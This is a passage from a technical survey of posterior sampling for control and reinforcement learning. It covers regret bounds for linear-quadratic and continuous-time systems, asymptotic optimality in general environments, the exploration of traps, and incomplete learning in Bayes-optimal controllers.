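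Ouyang and colleagues build this restriction into the prior by truncating a normal distribution to a compact set in which the Riccati equation always has a unique positive definite solution, which keeps the gains bounded. They also assume that every gain the controller might draw stabilises the true system, with a spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue of the closed-loop matrix) of at most some δ < 1. They use the same redraw schedule as Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues used for finite systems, except that a redraw is triggered when the determinant of the posterior covariance halves rather than when visits double.

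Under these assumptions, they use the matching identity to derive a Bayesian regret bound of Õ(√T). The bound includes a factor of (1 − δ)^(−2.5), which is about 316 for δ = 0.9 and 100,000 for δ = 0.99.

The stability assumption is stronger than it looks because the true system comes from the same prior, so the optimal gain for practically every model in the prior has to stabilise practically every other model. A prior can include both (0.9, 0.5) and (1.3, 1.0), but it can't include either of them together with (1.5, 0.2). The designer therefore needs to know the system fairly well in advance.

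In their simulations, Ouyang and colleagues used the true system to define the permitted set of models, so the prior contained information a real controller would not have. They also tried δ = 2, which allows destabilising draws. Regret averaged over 500 runs still grew sublinearly, which suggests that the assumption ruling out such draws may be stricter than necessary.

The proof has a gap in higher dimensions. It assumes that a matrix with spectral radius δ shrinks every vector by at least the factor δ, which is true for scalars but not for matrices in general. For example, the closed-loop matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and the one with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5) both have spectral radius 0.5, so either gain stabilises the system if the controller keeps using it. But if the controller alternates between them at every step, the state grows about 4.5-fold every two steps. The argument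 works if the norm of every closed-loop matrix, and not only its spectral radius, is below 1.

### Regret for a fixed system

Abeille and Lazaric (2017), in *Thompson Sampling for Linear-Quadratic Control Problems*, bound the regret for a fixed true system with one state and one control. They replace the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the least-squares estimate, its spread matched to a confidence region. The controller redraws whenever a draw falls outside an admissible set, which limits the size of the model's coefficients and its optimal cost. The true system must belong to this set. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, they do not assume that every draw stabilises the true system from the start.

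Without a known prior, the drawn and true models no longer have the same optimal cost on average. The proof instead relies on optimistic draws, whose optimal cost is no higher than the true model's. If the controller does worse than an optimistic draw predicts, the prediction was wrong, and the data will correct it.

The controller must redraw often enough to get optimistic models regularly, but each change of gain can add regret. In the 2017 analysis, the best compromise gives a regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this is 10,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T.

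A year later, Abeille and Lazaric reduced the rate to Õ(√T) in *Improved Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Linear Quadratic Control Problems*. As the controller learns, successive draws become more alike, so switching between them adds less regret. They showed that the total regret from switching is of order √T even if the controller redraws at every step. This part of the proof works in any dimension. However, they could bound the probability of an optimistic draw only for systems with one state variable, and they conjectured that a similar bound holds in general.

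In *Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*, Kargin, Lale and colleagues (2022) proved the result for any number of states. They consider models in which the true system's optimal gain has no higher cost than it has in the true system. These models are all optimistic, since each model's own optimal gain does at least as well. In the scalar example, they are the models with |a − 0.842b| ≤ 0.479. The boundary of this set is almost flat near the true parameters, so a random draw has a fair chance of falling inside the set. For large T, this chance is at least about 0.16, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.

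Their controller also needs two safeguards against instability:

- In an initial phase, it adds random noise to every control, so that the data cover all directions of the state space. The phase lasts until every gain it might draw stabilises the true system.
- It keeps each gain for a fixed number of steps, (2/γ) · ln(2√2·κ). Here γ is a stability margin, and κ limits both the size of the gains and the temporary growth that a stable matrix can cause.

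During the second phase, the effect of the starting state after n steps is at most √2·κ·exp(−γn/2) times its original size. The prescribed number of steps makes this factor one half, so the effect has at least halved before the controller changes the gain. For κ = 2 and γ = 0.2, the controller must wait about 17 steps.

The general bound contains the factor (n + d)^(n + d) for n states and d controls, which is 46,656 for four states and two controls. If the optimal closed-loop matrix is invertible, a polynomial in n and d replaces this factor, and the noisy phase can last for slightly more than ln T steps instead of slightly more than √T. The bound holds with high probability, but it does not limit the expected regret, because the state can grow enormously in the rare runs where stabilisation fails. Ouyang and colleagues chose to bound the expected regret for this reason.

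### Flight control in continuous time

Shirani Faradonbeh, Shirani Faradonbeh and Bayati (2022), in *Thompson Sampling Efficiently Learns to Control Diffusion Processes*, study the continuous-time version,

dx = (Ax + Bu)dt + dW,

where W is a Wiener process, the continuous-time counterpart of independent noise. Their method requires an initial stabilising gain, such as a cautious setting based on what engineers know about the aircraft. For a period τ, the controller uses this gain plus random noise, and then it draws its first model from the posterior. The probability that the new gain fails to stabilise the system falls exponentially in √τ. If the state starts to grow, the controller can draw again.

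After that, the controller adds no more noise, and the time between redraws grows in proportion to the time elapsed. If the posterior is still wide in some direction, new draws differ more from earlier ones, so the controls vary more and yield more information. The squared estimation error falls as ln t/√t, and regret grows as √T · ln T, which matches the scalar calculation up to logarithmic factors.

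The simulations use published models of two aircraft, the X-29A and the Boeing 747, and of blood glucose control. For the X-29A model, which has four states and two controls, Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues ran the stabilisation phase 1,000 times, with lengths between 4 and 20 seconds. Stabilisation failed less often when the phase was longer, in line with the theorem. They then ran the full method for 600 seconds, increasing the time between redraws by 10 percent each time, so the controller drew only about 35 models per run.

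Over 100 runs, posterior sampling had lower regret than a method that randomises its estimates, and the difference was largest in the worst runs. The results are for linear models, so they do not show how the method would perform with an aircraft's nonlinear behaviour.

| Source | System | Protection against instability | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Drawn from the prior | Every possible gain stabilises the true system | Õ(√T) on average over the prior |
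| Abeille and Lazaric (2017) | Fixed, one state and one control | Rejects inadmissible draws | Õ(T^(2/3)) with high probability |
| Abeille and Lazaric (2018) | Fixed, one state | Rejects inadmissible draws | Õ(√T) with high probability |
| Kargin and colleagues | Fixed, any dimension | Rejects inadmissible draws, adds noise at first, keeps each gain for a fixed time | Õ(√T) with high probability |
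| Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues | Fixed, continuous time | Starts from a stabilising gain with added noise | Õ(√T) |

### When regret can grow more slowly

No controller can improve on √T regret in general, but some families of systems allow regret to grow more slowly. *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, 2026) gives the best worst-case rate for each family, including systems where the controller receives only noisy measurements of the state.

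Let g be the squared difference between the optimal control laws of two models. Liu finds the smallest exponent ρ ≥ 1 such that the information separating any two models is at least a constant times g^ρ. If ρ = 1, the best possible regret is logarithmic. If ρ is larger, it is of order

T^(1 − 1/ρ).

T steps cannot reliably separate two models that differ by g if T·g^ρ is below 1, so differences of up to about g = T^(−1/ρ) can go undetected. Using the wrong law increases the loss by about g per step, or T·g in total.

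When a and b are both unknown, the models on a line a − bk = c can be told apart only when the gain varies. The information is then proportional to the squared change in gain times the squared difference in b. Both factors are of order g, so ρ = 2 and the best rate is √T. If b is known, a can be learned under any gain, so ρ = 1. Liu cites a logarithmic bound by Jedra and Proutiere for systems with a known B and a known stabilising gain. The rough calculation for posterior sampling gives the same rate, since the posterior variance of a then falls as 1/t and the losses add up to about ln T.

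If the cost depends on something the controller never observes, regret can be linear. In one of Liu's examples, the best control is −θy/4, where y is the measurement, but θ affects only a hidden part of the state. The data contain no information about θ, so no controller can learn the right gain. If the cost depends only on measurements and controls, with fixed positive definite weights, the best rate is never worse than √T. Liu's controller achieves these rates by estimating the model and adding random test signals that shrink over time. Whether posterior sampling achieves them all without added signals is a separate question.

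### Nonlinear systems

A controller for a nonlinear system can sample control laws directly instead of models. The controller in Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems*, starts from an existing control law and builds a space of similar functions around it. It keeps a posterior over the function that gives each law's cost, samples a cost function from this posterior, and uses the law that has the lowest cost under that function. After a fixed time, it updates the posterior. The method thus treats each law as an arm in a bandit, and the controller never has to solve a planning problem.

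The estimated cost function converges exponentially fast to a neighbourhood of the true one, and the mean square of the state stays bounded. The regret bound has a part that decays exponentially and a constant part that comes from restricting the space of laws. If the best law lies outside that space, more data cannot remove the resulting loss. Zheng and colleagues also assume that similar control laws have similar costs. This is a strong assumption near the edge of stability, where, in the scalar example, the long-run average cost goes to infinity as a − bk approaches 1.

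Another approach is to plan cautiously. Model predictive control plans a limited number of steps ahead, applies the first control, and then plans again. In *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) plan for the worst model in a set containing a fixed share of the posterior probability. The set should shrink to the true model, so they need conditions for posterior consistency under feedback.

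A blind zone is a set of models that the controller cannot tell apart in a given context, meaning a particular state and control. The blind region is the union of all blind zones for that context. For x = 1 and u = −0.8, the models (a, b) = (0.9, 0.5) and (1.3, 1.0) are in the same blind zone because both predict an average next state of 0.5. For x = 1 and u = −0.4, (0.9, 0.5) shares a blind zone with (1.1, 1.0) instead. When the two contexts are combined, models share a blind zone only if they make the same prediction in both. The two predictions give two equations with a single solution for a and b, so the combined blind region is empty.

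The theorem of Li and colleagues covers countably many models with smooth, strictly positive transition densities. The posterior converges to the true model with probability 1 under two conditions:

1. The prior probability of the true model is positive.
2. The controller's history contains sequences of states and controls that converge to contexts whose combined blind region is empty.

A fixed gain can violate the second condition because every context then lies on the line u = −kx. In the scalar example, the condition holds if the controller uses each of two different gains infinitely often.

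The second condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the only models are (0.9, 0.5) and (1.3, 1.0), and the gain at step t is 0.8 + t^(−1/4). Every limiting context lies on the line u = −0.8x, where the two models make the same predictions. But the information per step falls only as 1/√t, so its sum is infinite and the posterior still converges to the true model.

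## General environments without repeated states

The blind-zone theorem of Li and colleagues still assumes that the controller observes the full state and that the same law governs every step. Many systems do not satisfy these assumptions. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* gives the example of a conversational program. The other person never returns to an earlier state, so counting how often each transition occurs does not help.

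Leike and colleagues extended posterior sampling to environments without repeated states. Their theorem covers any finite or countable set of models in which every model has positive prior probability. Actions and observations take finitely many values, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A model's prediction of the next observation can depend on the entire history, so models can include hidden states, rules that change over time and irreversible choices. The set can contain every system that a computer program can simulate, since there are only countably many programs.

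The controller draws a model from the posterior, follows that model's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which at most a fraction εₜ of the discount weight remains. In the 2016 version, εₜ decreases to zero, so the controller keeps later models for longer. With γ = 0.9 and εₜ = 1/t, it keeps a model drawn at time 1,000 for 66 steps and one drawn at time 1,000,000 for 132 steps.

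Under the theorem, the expected value gap tends to zero whichever model in the set is true, which means the controller is asymptotically optimal in mean. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think a rate is probably impossible for such large sets of models. The schedule also needs a small correction, because the proof works only at the times when the controller draws a new model.

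### A limit on the total prediction error

The theorem relies on the positive prior probability of the true model. Let m be the mixture, the average of all models weighted by the prior:

m(h) = Σ w(θ) · P(h | θ).

The true model is one term of this sum, so m(h) is at least w(θ*) · P(h | θ*) for every history h. Therefore

ln [P(h | θ*) / m(h)] ≤ ln(1/w(θ*)).

The expected value of the left-hand side is the KL divergence between the truth and the mixture over the whole history, which equals the sum of the expected divergences between their one-step predictions. This sum is at most ln(1/w(θ*)) for any policy and any number of steps.

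If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01, the limit is about 4.6 nats, so the expected divergence can exceed 0.1 nats on at most 46 steps. If the prior halves a model's probability with each extra bit of program length, the limit is about 700 nats for a system that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

Giving the true model positive prior probability w(θ*) is the strongest form of KL support. The true model has zero divergence from itself, so it lies in every KL neighbourhood, and each neighbourhood has prior probability at least w(θ*). Schwartz's proof only requires the evidence ratio to fall more slowly than any exponential, and here the ratio never falls below w(θ*).

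With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, by contrast, no single bias has positive probability, and the total divergence grows without limit. For a fair coin, the total is about 2.7 nats after 1,000 tosses and 6.2 nats after a million.

Because the total is finite, the part that remains after time t tends to zero. That remainder is the expected divergence between the mixture's and the true model's predictions of the entire future, so the mixture eventually predicts the long-run future almost as well as the true model. Leike and colleagues get the same convergence from a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. This convergence holds only for the policy the controller follows, so the proof has to extend it to the policies that matter for the choice of action.

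### The proof

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) explains the idea by sorting the models into three groups. The first contains models whose optimal policies also work well in the true system, so drawing them does no harm. The second contains models that predict more reward than the true system can give, and following their policies reveals the error. The third contains models that predict too little reward. Following their policies may never reveal the error, but drawing a model from the first group does, because the controller then receives more reward than the third group's models predict.

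This is hard to make precise when rewards are random, so the full proof takes another route:

1. The posterior probability of each model converges with probability 1, and that of θ* stays above zero. Eventually a finite set of surviving models holds nearly all of the posterior probability.
2. If any given model were true, the mixture's predictions would converge to that model's. It follows that the average distance between the models' predictions and the mixture's, weighted by the posterior, tends to zero. Each surviving model keeps a positive weight in this average, so its predictions under the controller's policy must approach those of the mixture, and hence those of θ*.
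3. Let p be the lowest posterior probability that any surviving model has from then on. The controller draws a given surviving model twice in a row with probability at least p², and then follows its policy for at least one effective horizon. A disagreement under that policy therefore appears in the controller's own data, reduced at most by the factor p². For p = 0.1, a disagreement of 0.0001 under the controller's policy allows one of at most 0.01 under the surviving model's policy.
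4. The drawn model and the true model therefore assign nearly the same value to each of their two optimal policies. By the same chain of inequalities as for finitely many models, the drawn policy is nearly optimal in the true system.

### Losses late in a stretch

The third step is correct at the moment of a draw. Later in the stretch, the controller's actions may already be inconsistent with the true model's policy, in which case the factor p² no longer applies.

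Suppose γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so a draw lasts 44 steps. Every reward is 0.5, with two exceptions:

- On the first step, the controller chooses between A and B. B pays 0.5. A pays 1 with probability 0.51 under the true model and 0.49 under the only rival, and otherwise pays 0.
- If the controller chose B, the last step offers an extra action D, which pays 1 under the true model and 0 under the rival.

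The true model's policy is to choose A, because an expected gain of 0.01 now is worth more than an extra 0.5 after 43 steps, which has a discounted value of 0.0054. The rival model's policy is to choose B and ignore D. The controller therefore never tries D, and only the results of A distinguish the two models, at 0.0008 nats per use.

This choice can recur in later stretches, with A's advantage always equal to the current ε. Each use of A gives about 8ε² nats of evidence. If ε tends to zero and these stretches are far enough apart, the total evidence stays finite and the rival's posterior probability stays positive. Whenever the controller draws the rival, it reaches the last step and gives up half a unit of reward. The value gap at that point is at least 0.05, so the expected gap does not tend to zero.

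The theorem holds if ε stays fixed. The controller also has a positive probability of drawing the same model any given number of times in a row, so the proof can cover as long a horizon as necessary, and the gap at the start of a stretch still tends to zero. The discount weight at every later step in the stretch is at least ε times the weight at the start. The expected gap at that step is therefore at most 1/ε times the drawn policy's gap at the start (20 times for ε = 0.05), so it also tends to zero.

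*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies the 2016 theorem to games between several learners. Each player's environment includes the other players, so the set of models has to include the behaviour of controllers that use that same set. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a set with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. They conclude that each player's strategy is nearly a best response to the others with probability tending to 1. Their controllers also let ε shrink, so holding ε constant would close the same gap in their argument.

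### Uncountable sets of models

A continuous prior assigns probability zero to every model, so the proof fails. Its second step divides by the prior probability of the true model, and its third step requires a positive probability of drawing the same model twice.

Some uncountable sets of models are also impossible to learn. Suppose that at every step the controller guesses a bit, sees the actual bit, and earns 1 if the guess was right. The models are all infinite sequences of bits, and the prior treats each bit as a fair coin toss, so past bits contain no information about the next one. A controller that knows the sequence earns 1 per step, and every other controller earns 0.5 on average over the prior. The divergence between the truth and the mixture is ln 2 at every step.

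A theorem for uncountable sets therefore has to restrict the models, and most existing theorems do this by assuming restarts or repeated states. Goo and Hong cover finite Markov decision processes and systems whose transition probabilities are a linear mixture with finitely many unknown coefficients. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) studies tasks that never restart, with S states and A actions. Its controller chooses at random when to draw a new model from the posterior. The Bayesian regret after T steps is Õ(τS√(AT)), where τ is an upper bound on the time needed to estimate any policy's average reward accurately.

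*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves sublinear regret bounds for continuous, unbounded state spaces, using a Gaussian process (a prior over smooth functions) to model the unknown dynamics. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) allows hidden states and a general set of parameters, but assumes that the task restarts after each episode.

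An alternative to sampling is optimism, which means planning for a favourable model. According to *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), optimistic controllers are asymptotically optimal in any finite or compact class of environments, though the definition of compactness must exclude sets like the set of all bit sequences. For posterior sampling, the question about uncountable sets that Leike and colleagues left open has only partial answers.

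### Excursions that never stop

In the excursion example of Leike and colleagues, the value gap converges to zero in mean but not on individual runs. Leaving the base is never worthwhile in the true model, but in rival model k it becomes worthwhile after time k.

Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1/2 and rival k has 1/(2k(k + 1)). A failed excursion at time t rules out the rivals up to k = t, leaving the rest with a combined posterior probability of 1/(t + 2). That is about one in a thousand after a failure at time 1,000 and one in a million after a failure at time 1,000,000. Staying at the base provides no evidence against the remaining rivals, so their probability stays the same until the next excursion, which is why the excursions never stop.

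Committing to a whole horizon prevents convergence. After the first move of an excursion, the committed controller always continues, so the gap there stays at 0.045 or more for γ = 0.9. A controller that drew a new model at that point would nearly always draw the true one and turn back. After a failure at time 1,000, its expected loss from that decision would be about a thousandth as large.

Leike and colleagues expected that redrawing at every step would give strong asymptotic optimality under strong assumptions on discounting. The steps of their proof are enough to show this for a fixed discount factor. The posterior and the predictions of the surviving models converge both on average and with probability 1, so on almost every run, the chance that a new draw has a noticeably suboptimal policy tends to zero. If the controller redraws at every step, its value also depends on later draws,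 but the same result applies to them at all times, so the value gap tends to zero with probability 1.

The same argument shows that weak asymptotic optimality holds for a fixed discount factor and draws of fixed length, which was an open question. Each draw is a new random choice, and its chance of being bad tends to zero. By a law of large numbers for martingales, the share of bad draws also tends to zero on almost every run. Since each draw lasts a fixed number of steps (29 for ε = 0.05), the time average of the gap tends to zero too.

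If the effective horizon grows, the agent acts on a bad draw for longer, and the argument needs further conditions. Both *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* call posterior sampling weakly optimal and cite the 2016 paper, but that paper proves optimality only in mean.

But as in Chain, redrawing at every step makes long plans slow to test. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* instead plans expeditions of different lengths that maximise expected information gain. At each step, it follows one of them with a probability that increases with the expected gain. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so the exploration probability tends to zero.

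In simulated 10 × 10 grids, this agent performed about as well as posterior sampling, and in 20 × 20 grids it did better. This is probably because both could plan only six steps ahead, so the sampling controller moved at random when it drew a model in which the reward was farther away.

Strong guarantees are also possible without a model of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a controller that predicts its own future return for each action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from a fixed share of random actions. Its prior must give positive probability to the true distribution of returns, which depends on the controller's own policy. For any ε > 0, one can then choose its settings so that, with probability 1, the value gap eventually stays below ε.

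### Recoverability and regret

Regret also counts the lasting effects of earlier mistakes, so Leike and colleagues assume recoverability to bound it. Suppose one controller follows the optimal policy up to time t, another follows any other policy, and both act optimally from then on. Recoverability requires the difference between their expected values at time t to tend to zero as t grows, even for the worst earlier policy. In the terms of Adelman and colleagues, state regret divided by the remaining discount weight must tend to zero.

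The discount weights must also be positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than time. Under these conditions, every controller that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The proof converts a bound on discounted losses into one on their plain sum. If the normalised discounted shortfall stays below ε from time t₀ on, regret after m steps is at most

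t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon at time m. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, regret after a million steps is at most about 20,000, or 0.02 per step.

A constant discount factor makes recoverability a strict condition. Suppose a wrong move takes a machine offline for ten steps, during which it receives a reward of 0 instead of 1 per step. For γ = 0.9, the best attainable value just after the mistake is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 instead of 1, whether the mistake happens at step 100 or step 1,000,000. Recoverability therefore fails even though the machine always comes back online. To satisfy the condition, a system would have to allow faster and faster recovery over time. Bandits satisfy it because a mistake does not affect later rewards.

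The condition is much milder if the effective horizon grows. Leike and colleagues suggest discount weights of exp(−√t)/√t. For ε = 0.05, these give an effective horizon of about 600 steps at time 10,000 and 6,000 steps at time 1,000,000. Losing ten steps reduces the value by about 5 percent at the earlier time and 0.5 percent at the later one. With a growing horizon, every weakly communicating finite system is recoverable, even if the controller cannot observe its state.

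Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever and another gives 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing. For γ = 0.9, the second has the higher discounted value, 0.52 against 0.50. A controller with the true model therefore chooses the second option and, from the eighth step on, gets 0.5 less reward per step than the first would have given.

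### Traps

Recoverability also rules out traps, situations that the controller can never leave. Asymptotic optimality in mean does not require recoverability, but achieving it can lead the controller into traps if there are any.

Suppose pressing a red button destroys a machine. One model, with a prior probability of 0.001, matches the true environment except that pressing the button brings maximal reward forever. No observation before the first press can distinguish the two, so if the system is deterministic, the model's posterior probability stays at or above 0.001 until then. The optimal policy under this model is to press the button at once, so the chance that the controller has not pressed it after 5,000 draws is below 1 percent. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because it might contain a hidden treasure.

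*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* generalises this objection to every agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It assumes that the true environment never offers a value close to permanent maximal reward. Then, with probability 1, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, there are no more recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The paper calls an agent that can no longer cause its own destruction incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world could normally do so.

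The proof uses models like the one with the button. For every n, some computable environment behaves like the true one until the agent has tried a given course of action n times, and then gives maximal reward forever. An agent that stopped after n − 1 attempts would be far from optimal in that environment, so the agent has to keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 percent. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, for opportunities that recur with positive frequency.

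One reply is to give positive prior probability only to models that do not reward pressing the button. A posterior-sampling agent then has no reason to press it, but the designer has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. The common assumption that every mistake is reversible avoids the problem in theory, but an algorithm that relies on this assumption can fail catastrophically where it is false.

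Another response is to accept a weaker guarantee. The paper itself proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, such as a human operator. Mentee hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. If its effective horizon is bounded, it performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and the probability of handing over tends to zero. In a simple simulation with irreversible failures, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor must avoid disasters but doesn't have to be good at the task. If the mentor never tries a valuable action, Mentee is not guaranteed to find it.

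A third option is to weigh the possible benefit of an experiment against the reward it could lose. Suppose the machine earns 0.5 per step and the chance that the button brings maximal reward is 0.001. Pressing the button has an expected value of about 0.001, compared with 0.5 for not pressing it. A Bayes-optimal controller would not press it, but posterior sampling eventually does.

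## Why the Bayes-optimal controller may stop learning

A Bayes-optimal controller doesn't press the red button because the expected loss is too high. The same calculation can keep it from ever trying a harmless action that is better than any it has found. It then gets less reward than it could, forever, even though its prior gave the true model positive probability. This is called incomplete learning. Posterior sampling does no better than the Bayes-optimal controller in expectation under the prior, and often does worse, but it finds the better action in many of these problems.

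### A safe arm and a risky arm

Suppose a bandit has a safe arm that always pays 0.5. The risky arm either always pays 1, with prior probability p, or always pays 0, so a single pull reveals which. The discount factor is 0.9.

Staying with the safe arm forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A controller that tries the risky arm first and then keeps the better arm gets 10 if the risky arm is good and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if it is bad. Its expected return is

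10p + 4.5(1 − p) = 4.5 + 5.5p,

which is at least 5 if p is at least 1/11, or about 0.091. Below that value, the Bayes-optimal controller never tries the risky arm. The safe arm gives no information about the risky one, so the calculation comes out the same at every later step.

Take p = 0.05. A controller that knew the truth would get 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.25 on average, so the Bayes-optimal controller loses 0.25. Posterior sampling, with a fresh draw at every step, pulls the risky arm with probability 0.05 until it has tried it once. It always finds out eventually, after 20 steps on average. The expected discounted losses are:

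| Controller | Risky arm pays 1 | Risky arm pays 0 | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal (never tries it) | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Posterior sampling | 3.28 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Tries it at once | 0 | 0.5 | 0.475 |

Sampling loses less than trying the arm at once because it usually postpones the test, and discounting makes a later test cheaper.

Without discounting, the order changes. The Bayes-optimal controller's average regret grows by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per step, while that of posterior sampling never exceeds 0.95 in total. After 38 steps, sampling is ahead for good. A controller that plans with a higher discount factor would also behave differently. The general threshold for trying the risky arm is

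p ≥ (1 − γ)/(2 − γ),

so at p = 0.05 a Bayes-optimal controller with γ = 0.95 tries it immediately. But for every fixed γ below 1, there are positive values of p at which it never does.

### Stopping after bad luck

In this example, the controller never starts to explore. More often, it explores for a while and gives up too early. This happens in the doctor example when θ₁ and θ₂ have equal prior probabilities (A succeeds 80 or 20 percent of the time, B 40 percent) and γ = 0.9. The Bayes-optimal doctor gives A until its failures outnumber its successes by two, then switches to B permanently. By then θ₁ has a probability of 1/17, and the information from another trial of A is no longer worth the successes the doctor would expect to lose by not giving B.

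If θ₁ is true, this happens with probability (0.2/0.8)² = 1/16. The greedy doctor permanently stops giving A as soon as failures are one ahead, which happens with probability 1/4. With γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal doctor permanently stops only when failures are four ahead, which happens with probability 1/256. After two more failures than successes, the sampling doctor still gives A to one patient in 17, and so recovers from bad luck.

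Economists first studied the problem as one of pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a shop that chooses among a finite number of prices without knowing the demand at each. Even if the shop follows the optimal policy, it may never learn which price is best. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, studied discounted bandits, where the optimal rule can settle on an inferior arm.

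*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) treats more general control problems. Under general conditions the controller's beliefs converge, as the martingale argument suggests, but under the optimal policy they concentrate on the true parameter in some problems and not in others. When learning is incomplete, the controller has reached a belief at which its preferred action no longer helps it distinguish between the models it still considers possible.

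*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example with a continuous range of prices. At price x, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9x under one model and 0.8 − 0.3x under the other. The best prices are about 0.78 and 1.33, respectively. At a price of 1, both models give a probability of 0.5, so sales at that price don't help distinguish between them.

Suppose the seller gives the second model a probability of 2/3 and sets the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer. That price is 1, where sales are uninformative about which model is true, so the belief stays at 2/3 and the price stays at 1. The seller earns 0.5 per customer indefinitely, instead of the 0.544 or 0.533 possible under the true model, a loss of 8 or 6 percent. Harrison and colleagues show that prices can also converge to the uninformative price from other starting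 points.

This seller looks only one customer ahead, but McLennan showed in 1984 that with two linear demand models and discounting, even the optimal policy, which takes future customers into account, can end at the uninformative price with positive probability. Posterior sampling avoids that price in this example because it always charges 0.78 or 1.33. At a belief of 2/3 it earns 0.455 from the next customer, compared with 0.5 for the seller who charges 1, but its loss per customer shrinks as it learns. A seller can also keep a fixed distance from the uninformative price, and the belief then converges to the truth exponentially fast. The two modified pricing rules in the paper keep the total expected loss bounded however many customers arrive.

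### Acting on a single best estimate

Control theorists found a similar failure in controllers without a prior. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, studied a controller that always acts on the maximum-likelihood model, the model under which the data so far are most probable. They proved that the estimate converges to a model θ̂ that gives the same transition probabilities as the true model under π̂, the policy the controller ends up using. But θ̂ may give wrong probabilities under other policies, and π̂ may not be optimal.

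Mandl showed in 1974 that the estimate converges to the true model if, for every action in every state, any two models give different distributions of outcomes. This requirement is also the core of Kim's condition for posterior sampling. Even the two-armed bandit violates it, because the safe arm has the same distribution of outcomes under every model.

The errors that survive all lie in one direction. Let J(θ, π) be the average reward of policy π in model θ, and J(θ) the best attainable average. In the limit,

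J(θ̂) = J(θ̂, π̂) = J(θ*, π̂) ≤ J(θ*).

The first equality holds because π̂ is optimal for θ̂, and the second because the two models agree under π̂. So the controller can keep a model that is too pessimistic, but not one that is too optimistic, because acting on an optimistic model produces data that contradict it.

In 1982, Kumar and Becker used this asymmetry to design a remedy, a controller that adds a bonus to the log-likelihood of models with a high attainable reward. The weight of the bonus tends to infinity, but more slowly than the number of steps, so evidence that keeps accumulating outweighs it. In the two-arm example, both models fit the safe arm's results equally well, so any bonus makes the controller choose the model in which the risky arm is good. It therefore tests that arm at once, whatever p is. At p = 0.05, the expected loss from doing so is 0.475. *Reward Biased Maximum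 Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) proves that a version of this method has regret of order log T in finite Markov decision processes. In the paper's simulations, that version had lower regret than both UCRL2 and the posterior-sampling controller of Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues.

The problem recurs wherever a program fits a model and then optimises a policy for it. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) points out that current learning systems such as DreamerV3 work this way, and adds a reward bonus to the model's training. The bonus raised DreamerV3's average score on a standard set of Atari games from 97 to 153 percent of the human level.

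Incomplete learning also depends on the true system staying fixed. According to *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control*, when a controller acts on its current estimate, that estimate can converge with positive probability to a wrong value at which the controller's actions are uninformative. If the true parameter drifts away from that value at a critical rate, the controller may escape it.

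### The "good enough" effect

In all these examples, a different prior or more patience might have helped. Orseau proved that neither is enough if the set of models includes every computable environment, and Leike gives a version of the proof. For any prior that gives all of these environments positive probability, the Bayes-optimal controller ends up with a permanent value gap of 1/2 in at least one of them.

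The proof begins with an environment μ in which the controller can either stay where it is and receive a reward of 1/2 per step, or go on an excursion that gives no reward. An excursion that starts at time t lasts so long that the return from time t is at most 1/t.

1. Suppose the controller went on excursions forever in μ. Its predictions about its own policy become accurate in the long run, so at a late departure it would expect a return close to zero.
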